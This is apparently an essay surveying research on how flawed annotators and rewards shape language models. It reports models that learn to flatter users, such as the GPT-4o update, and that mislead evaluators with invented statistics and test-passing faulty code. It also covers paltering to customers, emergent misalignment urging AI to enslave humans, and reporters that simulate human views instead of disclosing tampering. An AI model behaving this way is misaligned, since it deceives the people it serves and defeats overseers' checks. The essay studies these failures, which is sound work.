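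Theorists have since tried to explain when students surpass their teachers. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that this can happen in simple mathematical models. A student may correct for a teacher that fitted its own training data too closely, or it may favour a type of simple solution better suited to the task. A student can also learn the easy part of a task from its teacher and supply the hard part from its own pretraining. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines the role of complementary knowledge. A 60% accurate student and a 70% accurate teacher might produce a 75% accurate model if they know different things. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) had already linked the size of the gain to how much the student disagrees with its teacher.

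If these explanations are right, a model should do fairly well with an ignorant annotator. Someone who knows nothing about zircon crystals will label claims about them inconsistently, and the model can fill in the chemistry from the text it was trained on. But an annotator who holds a false belief will give consistent labels that contradict that text.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a more relevant case, in which the teacher has learned to rely on a feature that goes with the right answer in some groups of examples but not in others. According to its theorems, whether the student surpasses the teacher depends on factors including how similarly the two represent the groups and how common each group is in the data.

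### Unskilled and hurried supervisors

Burns and colleagues had their supervisors label examples. Ye and colleagues extended the experiment to written answers and added preference training, which brings it much closer to how developers train assistants. Their tasks were school mathematics problems, SQL database queries, and general instructions mixed with unsafe requests that the model should refuse.

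In most of their experiments, Ye and colleagues used small language models as the annotators. They trained a small model on half of each dataset, with correct answers, and had it write example answers for the other half. They trained another copy to compare answers by teaching it to distinguish correct answers from the first model's early attempts. The annotator models had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the models that learned from them had 7 or 70 billion.

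Students fine-tuned on the flawed examples beat their supervisors on every task but did much worse than the same models trained on correct examples. Several rounds of DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. To find out why, Ye and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with a judge that always chose the better answer. This time DPO improved the model, even though it had first been fine-tuned on flawed examples. The unreliable comparisons, and the heavy penalty on changing the model that they require, were therefore a large part of the problem.

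Ye and colleagues proposed iterative label refinement, which instead uses the same comparisons to repair the example answers. Each round works as follows.

1. Split the example answers into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the pretrained model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the prompts from the half it didn't see.
4. Show the annotator the existing answer and the new one, and ask which is better.
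5. Where the annotator prefers the new answer, put it in the dataset, but replace at most 15% of the answers per round, starting with the choices the annotator is most confident about.
6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the repaired dataset.

The split matters because a model that answers a prompt from its own training data tends to repeat the mistake it memorised. Starting afresh in the last step lets the new model differ a lot from the previous one without inheriting its errors. DPO instead keeps adjusting the same model towards whatever the annotator seems to like. Label refinement did better than DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. The annotator was still necessary, since performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced the old answers with new ones without asking the annotator to compare them.

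They state that the dataset will improve as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. This also requires the new answers to be about as good as the old ones. Suppose 60 prompts each have an old answer and a new one, exactly one of which is right, and the new answer is right for 30 prompts. An annotator who chooses correctly 60% of the time replaces 18 wrong answers with right ones and 12 right answers with wrong ones. If the new answer is right for only 15 prompts, the same annotator gains 9 right answers and loses 18. The method therefore relies on weak-to-strong generalisation to supply good replacements.

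Ye and colleagues then tried it with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 instructions, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a "random forest", described an imaginary forest. Another worker, given the choice, replaced this with the model's description of the machine-learning method. Over two rounds, label refinement kept improving the model. DPO improved it slowly when the penalty on change was heavy; when the penalty was light, DPO improved it quickly at first and then hardly at all. The results most resembled the simulations with poor examples but good comparisons, so the time limit seems to have hurt the workers' writing more than their judgement.

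The study is a limited guide to preference training in general. It tested DPO but not the older method with a separate reward model, and GPT-4o judged the answers in the instruction-following tasks.

### Mistakes that people believe

A worker who doesn't know what a random forest is can still recognise a good explanation of one, but a young-Earth believer has probably already seen the geologists' answer and rejected it. Suppose the 60 prompts are about the age of the Earth, and members of the young-Earth panel choose between the existing answer and a new one for each. The new answer is right for 30 prompts and the existing answer for the other 30. The panel picks the true answer 30% of the time, so the dataset gains 9 true answers and loses 21. A method that repairs hurried annotators' mistakes would remove more true answers than it added in this case.

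Nobody seems to have recruited people who hold a particular false belief, trained a model on their labels, and measured how far the error spreads. The closest evidence comes from researchers who made examples false on purpose.

The simplest way to give a model wrong answers is to put them in the prompt as examples. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues found that giving the examples random labels barely reduced accuracy on many classification tasks, apparently because models used the examples mostly to learn the format and the range of possible answers. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues instead reversed every label, so that favourable film reviews counted as negative. Large models followed the reversed labels, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meaning. The same year, Danny Halawi, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt found that models given false examples were often more accurate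 if the answer was read from an intermediate layer, before later layers had copied the error.

The models in these studies are old, but the pattern matches what Burns and colleagues found in fine-tuning, where student models ignored random errors and copied systematic ones. Errors in a prompt affect the model only while the prompt is present, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself and can affect its answers on subjects that the wrong answers didn't cover. An early example was Joshi and colleagues' experiment with popular misconceptions, in which training on false answers to some questions made the model less truthful about unrelated ones.

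In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes, without telling the user about them. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or declared that AI should enslave humans. Other groups soon produced the same effect, known as emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. Researchers at OpenAI found it after training models on incorrect answers in several fields, and reversed it with a few hundred good examples.

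In one of Betley and colleagues' controls, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the same code did not make the model malicious elsewhere. The model's behavior elsewhere seems to have depended on what the examples suggested about their author's intentions as well as on what was wrong with them. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice may seem not to care what happens to the patient. The young-Earth panel gives correct answers about capital cities and sincere but wrong ones about rocks, so its labels don't suggest malice. A model trained on them might well learn to be wrong only about the distant past and behave normally otherwise, though this is a guess from experiments with other kinds of error.

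A narrow error could still make the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on erroneous human supervision made models perform worse than the pretrained models they started from. Weak-to-strong generalisation means only that the student does better than its supervisor. On claims about the Earth's age, the panel's average member is right 30% of the time, so a student could do better than that and still get most of them wrong.

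### Rewards that ignore the right answer

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a program usually compares the model's answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, using worse and worse substitutes for the correct key. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

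| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching its most common answer, on problems where that was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The same rewards mostly failed on models from the Llama and OLMo families, and sometimes made them worse, so these results don't show that it hardly matters whether annotators are right. The Qwen model had an unusual tendency to write Python code as it reasoned, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with at most 35% for answers without code. Training with the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using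 Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

The training algorithm clips, or limits, how far one update can change the probability of an output. Shao and colleagues derived that clipping has a bias that can strengthen what the model was already likely to write, even when rewards are random. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out on average, because the algorithm scores each answer relative to others for the same problem. When they removed clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they warn that large gains on Qwen models can arise without any real improvement in capability.

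Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. On a 2025 competition, whose questions postdate the model's training text, rewards not based on the correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

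Neither explanation accounts for all the results. According to Gupta and Joshi, some researchers calculate that the clipping bias is too small to matter and find that strong models from other families also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of a partly trained OLMo-2 model from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, although each problem it practised on was just an instruction to solve a maths problem followed by random tokens. The result was very different without the instruction. Neither the rewards nor the problems contained any mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability.

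These experiments therefore support the view that post-training brings out what a model has already learned, but they are less reassuring about annotators with false beliefs. Random rewards don't favour any particular belief, so they can't steer a model towards a false one. The wrong answers that Shao and colleagues rewarded had no common theme either, and the researchers suggest that many were close to the truth. Some answer keys that are meant to be wrong also contain right answers by accident. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a further check of its supposedly wrong labels, and Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of them turned out to be correct. When the wrong labels were truly wrong, the loss in accuracy grew steadily with their share, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

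### Rewards that follow a pattern

The theory of random errors carries over to rewards almost unchanged. Gupta and Joshi give the strength of the training signal as

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers refused).

If both shares equal r, this is the factor 1 − 2r from Angluin and Laird's theory, and here too a negative value means that training moves the model away from the truth. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed at 30%.

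Even at a low rate, errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage than random ones. In another experiment, on arithmetic, the checker rewarded correct answers and any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write the word and got only 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When a trigger like this earned a reward only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how much more reward the trigger brought than an ordinary answer, and on how often the model produced it before training.

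For the young-Earth panel, J is 0.8 on ordinary claims. On the Earth's age, a randomly chosen annotator rewards 70% of false answers and rejects 70% of true ones, so J is −0.4. A developer who measured J over all 1,000 claims would get 0.68 and see no cause for concern. A pretrained model that almost never answers "6,000 years" might be safe for a while, because training can reward only the answers a model produces. But if the same panel also wrote the example answers, fine-tuning would have taught the model to give that answer before the scoring began.

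## What happens when raters reward agreement over accuracy?

A rater usually sees the user's message along with the answer, and the message often shows what the user believes. For example, a user might write, "I think the Earth is about 6,000 years old. How old are its oldest rocks?" The model can accept the false date or correct it. If raters tend to prefer answers that accept it, preference training can make the model accept it more often, even if the model mostly corrected it at first.

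### From raters' choices to the model's answers

The size of this effect depends on how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the relationship from the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for turning choices into scores. Suppose again that 70% of raters prefer the false date, which puts its score about 0.85 ahead, and that the reward depends on nothing else.

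Preference training then looks for the model with the largest value of

average score − (1/β) × distance from the starting model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β is the strength of optimisation. A large β makes the penalty for moving away small. The ideal solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score).

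Training multiplies each answer's old probability by an exponential weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of endorsing the false date by 7/3.

| Optimisation strength β | Model that first endorsed the date 30% of the time | Model that first endorsed it 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 70% | 5% |
| 3 | 84% | 11% |
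| 6 | 99% | 62% |

At a strength of 2, the first model endorses the false date as often as raters prefer that answer. At a strength of 3, it endorses the date more often than raters prefer it. If the raters chose the date because they believed it was correct, then at a strength of 3 the model endorses that belief more often than the raters hold it.

Shapira and colleagues also give the size of the change. If p is the starting model's probability of endorsing the date, m₁ the average weight of endorsing answers, m₀ the average weight of corrections, and Z the average weight of all answers, then

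change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

For the first model at a strength of 1, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7/3 − 1) / 1.4, or 20 points. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model already confident in the truth barely changes, because p(1 − p) is close to zero when p is. The last column of the table shows this at low strengths. But the odds of endorsing the false date grow by the same factor for every model, and with enough optimisation the confident model also endorses it most of the time.

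Real rewards depend on much besides agreement. Under the general theorem, agreement with a false view rises exactly when it covaries with the exponential weight, that is, when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than answers overall. These averages can depend heavily on a few top-scoring answers. Suppose half of a model's answers endorse the false date and all score 1, while the other half correct it. One correction in a hundred scores 3, and the rest score 0. At a strength of 1, endorsement rises from 50% to about 70%. At a strength of 3, it falls to about 20%, because the corrections that score 3 now carry most of the weight. A few very high-scoring false answers would have the opposite effect.

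A developer can also use the reward model without further training, by having the language model write N answers and returning the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this method, called best-of-N selection. In the example, it returns the false date whenever at least one of the N answers contains it. If the model's answers endorse the date 30% of the time, the returned answer does so 51% of the time with two answers to choose from, 76% with four and 94% with eight. These figures would be the same for any majority of raters who preferred the false date, even 51%.

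### Flattering raters and believing raters

Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic to measure whether raters favour agreement. They consider every pair of answers in which one agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, so 70% becomes ln(0.7/0.3). They then average the results, weighting each pair by how likely the starting model is to produce it. With unlimited data and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, this average equals the mean score of agreeing answers minus the mean score of correcting ones. If the average is positive, weak optimisation makes the model agree more.

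The average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correction can be negative even if raters usually choose agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 0.5% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds is about −0.16, because the tenth answer's very low odds outweigh the small advantages of the other nine.

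In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may prefer an agreeing answer because it seems kind, even if they know it is wrong, or because they share the user's false belief. Given the user's message about 6,000 years, a rater who wants to flatter the user and a rater who believes in a young Earth would choose the same answer.

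When the user says that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, the flatterer now prefers the true answer, while the believer still prefers the false one. A developer can use this difference to estimate how much each motive contributes to raters' choices. Suppose 70% of raters choose the young-Earth answer when the user believes it, and 40% choose it when the user rejects it. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.41. If the two motives simply add up, agreement with the user contributes half the difference, or 0.63, and the raters' own belief contributes half the sum, or 0.22, so flattery is the main motive here.

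These two kinds of raters produce models that fail differently. Flatterers produce a model that tells users what they already think. The young-Earth panel would produce a model that also gives the false date to people who expressed no view and contradicts people who correctly say the Earth is old. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a user's false belief as sycophancy, so their measure would miss both errors.

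They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because that person always shares the belief in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but it would be worth testing because people who press a thumbs-up button in a chatbot are nearly always rating answers to their own messages.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias toward agreement in three open reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt combined a factual question with either a user's mistaken guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, or an objection to the model's previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the reward models scored the supportive answers higher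 on average.

The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but far from all. The exact share is uncertain. The instruction to support the user may have produced a warmer or more assertive style that reward models score highly regardless of content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts also contained no real misconception, including one in which the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

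They then divided the prompts by which kind of answer scored higher and applied best-of-N selection to a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. The theorem predicts this, but the test was not very demanding, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The prediction could have failed mainly if scores measured on one model's answers didn't apply to another's. In a separate comparison, a model agreed with mistaken users more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

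### Penalising agreement

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that is negative, prevents agreement from rising while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible. In the worked example λ is 0.85 at every strength, which cancels the raters' preference exactly. The model goes on endorsing the false date 30% of the time. The penalty therefore stops preference training from making matters worse, but does nothing about the errors the model started with.

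It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A user may imply a belief without stating it, for instance by asking why so-called experts lie about the climate, and an answer may accept the belief by not challenging it. Any detector will miss some of these cases, so training against it rewards the model for wording its agreement in ways the detector misses.

A harder requirement, to my mind the decisive one for annotators with false beliefs, would be easy to overlook in the formula.

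The penalty applies only where the user is wrong, so someone has to determine which users are wrong. If the young-Earth panel did this, it would penalise answers that agree with users who say the Earth is 4.5 billion years old. The developer therefore needs an anchor here also. Penalising all agreement would remove that need, but it would also penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises the related worry that a model trained to resist users may stop changing its answer when it should.

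Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues later proposed a similar penalty but did not train a model with it, so nobody yet knows whether it keeps the other benefits of preference training as well as their proof suggests.

### Raters who want the truth but can't check it

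Approval can diverge from accuracy even without flattery or false belief. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid evaluators more for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones, which gave them an incentive to be accurate. In one task, evaluators read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

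The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters with three rewards. One reward model learned from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers to their own prompts. Another learned from people who evaluated arguments about such passages without a time limit. The third reward, used for programming, depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, a check similar to the students' own. The table compares evaluators' performance before and after this training.

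| Reward | Rise in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Untimed evaluations | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two easiest program tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. In the second row, evaluators went from somewhat better than chance to worse than chance. If a developer had used the later verdicts as labels for the next round of training, the labels would have been wrong more often than right.

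Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented statistics were more convincing. The programs it wrote became harder to read, and the faulty ones got better at passing the simple tests that students wrote. One program passed every test its student evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the program from the model before training. The students had spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

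Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed rewards were probably the cause of the misleading answers. The models are old and the time limits were tight, but the mechanism requires only that some errors are harder for raters to notice than others. Training then favours the errors they miss.

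### Claims that stop following the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, came closer to measuring truth-tracking directly by changing the facts and checking whether the model's claims changed too. (The title refers to Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth.) In a simulated shop, an assistant had information about products, while the customer could see only the prices. The assistant either knew that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, knew that it lacked the feature, or had no information either way. The researchers compared Llama-3-8b before and after training that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

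| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training made the model better on adherence, Nozick's condition that one affirms a claim when it is true. When the feature was there, the model nearly always said so. But the model became much worse on sensitivity. Removing the feature lowered the rate of positive claims by about 76 percentage points before training and by only 30 afterwards. A developer who tested the assistant only on products with the desired feature would have seen an improvement.

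The training seems to have affected what the model told customers more than what it could work out. Liang and colleagues also asked the model about the feature in a multiple-choice format and used the probability it gave to each option as an estimate of its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between that estimate and what the model tells the customer. A value of 0 means the claims follow the estimate closely, and 1 means they are unrelated to it. The index rose by about 0.29 after training, although the estimate is itself just another answer from the model.

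Annotators who labelled each sentence true or false would still miss some misleading answers. The trained model did more of what Liang and colleagues call paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. Paltering also became the most harmful of the four behaviours they measured, and its estimated harm to customers' final choices nearly doubled. Yet customers gave more than 80% of the trained model's answers the top rating.

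### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with ChatGPT, which by the company's count had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial individually. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment by the company responsible, and it did not isolate the effect of the ratings. Still, Shapira and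 colleagues' conjecture would predict such an effect, since the people who gave the ratings had also written the prompts.

OpenAI's review missed the problem partly because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. A small group of users tried the new model and liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch requirements didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it launched the model because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. A model trained to please users will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased, so the good result added little independent evidence.

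OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. In its first statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". Training models to be friendly may carry a related risk. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper in *Nature* whose title states that training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy.

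### What preference training adds

Preference training can't fully explain sycophancy, because some of it appears before that training starts. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from pretrained to released, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They used multiple-choice questions, which let them read the probability of every option.

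They measured the lead of the model's own answer over the user's suggested answer, and how much the suggestion reduced it. A model that gives 95% to "4.5 billion years" and 5% to "6,000 years" has a lead of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If a suggestion reduces the lead by 2, the model keeps its answer. A more confident model with a lead of 6 also keeps its answer after losing 4, although the suggestion moved it twice as far. Counting changed answers would make the two models look equally resistant.

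Claims in the prompt already influenced every pretrained model, and a professor's claim had more influence than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of this influence came from mere repetition, since naming an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's recommendation. Later training mostly kept the ranking of sources but greatly increased the lead of each model's preferred answer over the alternatives, so the released models often changed their answers less than the pretrained ones did.

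The results were different when the user challenged an answer in conversation. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version gave them up more often than its pretrained counterpart, however firmly it had held them. When the user instead named a wrong alternative, the later versions switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same suggestion had changed only 12% to 52% of answers when it came before the question.

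Even when models do give way, raters' choices may not be the main cause. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues can't tell which part of the training was responsible, and other researchers disagree about the stage at which models learn to give way. The theory of amplification is compatible with all of these findings, because it takes the starting model's behaviour as given and predicts only how the reward will change it.

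Most of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are well behind the commercial systems of late 2026. The experiments also left out models that reason before they answer, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current assistants give way. But the warning about counting changed answers applies to any model, because a large lead protects wrong answers as well as right ones. A model that had firmly learned the young-Earth panel's dates would appear independent on such a test, even if it rejected a geologist's correction.

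## Do models represent truth apart from what people say?

A model that gives the Earth's age as 6,000 years may still have learned from geology textbooks that the Earth is far older. Joshi and colleagues trained tiny models on equations and found that the activations contained the true answer even when the model imitated an author who got it wrong. If large models are similar, a developer could try to extract the Earth's age from a model's activations without using the young-Earth panel. The developer would then have to distinguish what the model has learned about the Earth's age from what it has learned about authors' beliefs on the subject.

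### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that leave the diamond on its pedestal. But a plan that swapped the diamond for a fake, or tampered with the camera, could produce an equally good video. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the swap or the tampering somewhere, although nobody watching could see it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the system to report facts like these.

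The developers could add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple cases where people can see what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases. One, a direct translator, converts the predictor's representation of the room into an answer. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled, and the training data contain no such cases.

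Wrong labels favour the simulator over the direct translator. Suppose the developer trains a reporter on the panel's majority verdicts for the 1,000 claims. A direct translator would report what the model learned from geology, so its answers would differ from about 100 labels, while a simulator that predicts the panel's verdicts would match almost all of them. If she drops the 100 claims about the Earth's age, the two reporters match the other 900 labels equally well, and which one she gets depends on something other than the labels.

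Christiano and colleagues accept that training an honest reporter in some sense requires data with no systematic errors, because a simulator can copy them. They still consider the tie the more fundamental difficulty. A training method that favoured the translator when the labels were perfect would also tolerate a small share of errors, and they suggest three ways to enlarge that share. The first is to penalise an answer only when the annotator is confident that another is better. The second is to have another AI system point out how the annotator might be mistaken. The third is to look for methods that need fewer examples, since a reporter that learns from 10,000 could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. These measures suit annotators who are careless or unsure, but the panel's believers are sure of their answers and get one majority verdict in ten wrong, a thousand times the rate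 of 1 in 10,000.

Researchers have also tried to get reporters to translate the predictor's internal state, rather than simulate a person, without improving the labels. Developers could penalise complicated or slow reporters, hoping that simulating a person takes more work than translating. But if the predictor represents the room in far finer detail than people do, finding the diamond in that representation might take longer than imitating a human viewer. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a simulator can earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a viewer would believe.

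A cleverer check looks for signs of human reasoning in the answers. Suppose an obscure action has a 49% chance of tampering with the cameras and a 1% chance of really protecting the diamond, but people don't know that it has anything to do with cameras. The diamond then appears safe about half the time. When it does, a simulator reasons as a person would and treats the two explanations as equally likely, so it reports tampering a quarter of the time, protection a quarter of the time, and hardly ever both. A translator would report tampering 49% of the time and protection 1% of the time, with no connection between the two. The developers could therefore penalise the simulator's pattern without knowing what happened in any particular case. Christiano and colleagues describe how a simulator could adjust its answers to hide the pattern. They want methods that work in the worst case, so their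 counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would fail in practice. There is some reason for pessimism about language models, though, because a model that predicts human writing well may already contain most of a human simulator.

### Probes and the search for consistency

The simplest tool for reading a model's internal state is a probe. As a model processes a statement, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. To train a supervised truth probe, researchers choose the weights that best predict the true-or-false labels on a set of statements. If the young-Earth panel supplied the labels, the probe would match the panel's verdicts as closely as the activations allowed.

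But the developer could train the probe only on claims that nobody disputes. Annotators' labels on those claims can't settle the Earth's age by themselves, but the model's activations might link the undisputed claims to the disputed ones. If the model represents truth in the same way whatever the subject, a probe trained on claims about capitals and arithmetic would also separate true from false claims about rocks. Researchers call this hope easy-to-hard generalisation. The danger is that the model also represents what a creationist would accept, and the probe could learn that instead, because it fits the undisputed claims equally well.

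A year before the experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), exploits the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. They write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations for both versions. They then subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Finally they choose the probe's weights to minimise, on average over all questions,

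loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²,

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the probe gives to the two versions. The first term rewards consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero.

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" on the question of whether the Earth is over a billion years old, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Swapping the two values gives the same loss. CCS can therefore divide the answers into two groups without showing which group is true. A developer who has only annotators' agreement to go on faces the same ambiguity. Burns and colleagues reported the more accurate of the two readings, which they needed correct labels to identify.

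They suggest that claims joined by "and" could, in principle, settle which of a probe's two groups is the true one. Joining a true claim to a false one makes a false claim, and a probe with its groups swapped would label that combined claim true. The check could therefore rule out a wholesale reversal of true and false. But young-Earth believers also use "and" correctly, so the check could not show whether the probe tracks their view of the world or the geologists'.

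Over ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tested whether starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions would mislead the models. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%. A method for finding the truth when a model answers falsely should hold up in this way, but the bad examples had little effect on the other models, so the result depends on a single model that is now very old.

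### Alice's opinion

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in the way CCS requires. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any feature that divides the questions in two meets this requirement. One such feature is "a young-Earth believer would answer yes". A probe can give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" whenever a believer would answer yes, and the reverse whenever a believer would answer no. Its loss is zero, the same as a perfect truth probe's.

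The theorem doesn't show whether training would ever find such a probe, or whether a weighted sum of activations could express it. Farquhar and colleagues tested probes that were supposed to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Unsupervised probes of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, then often sorted the reviews by that word, and their accuracy at judging sentiment fell to chance. Next, the researchers described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied and inserted a randomly chosen opinion from her, which the probes then predicted.

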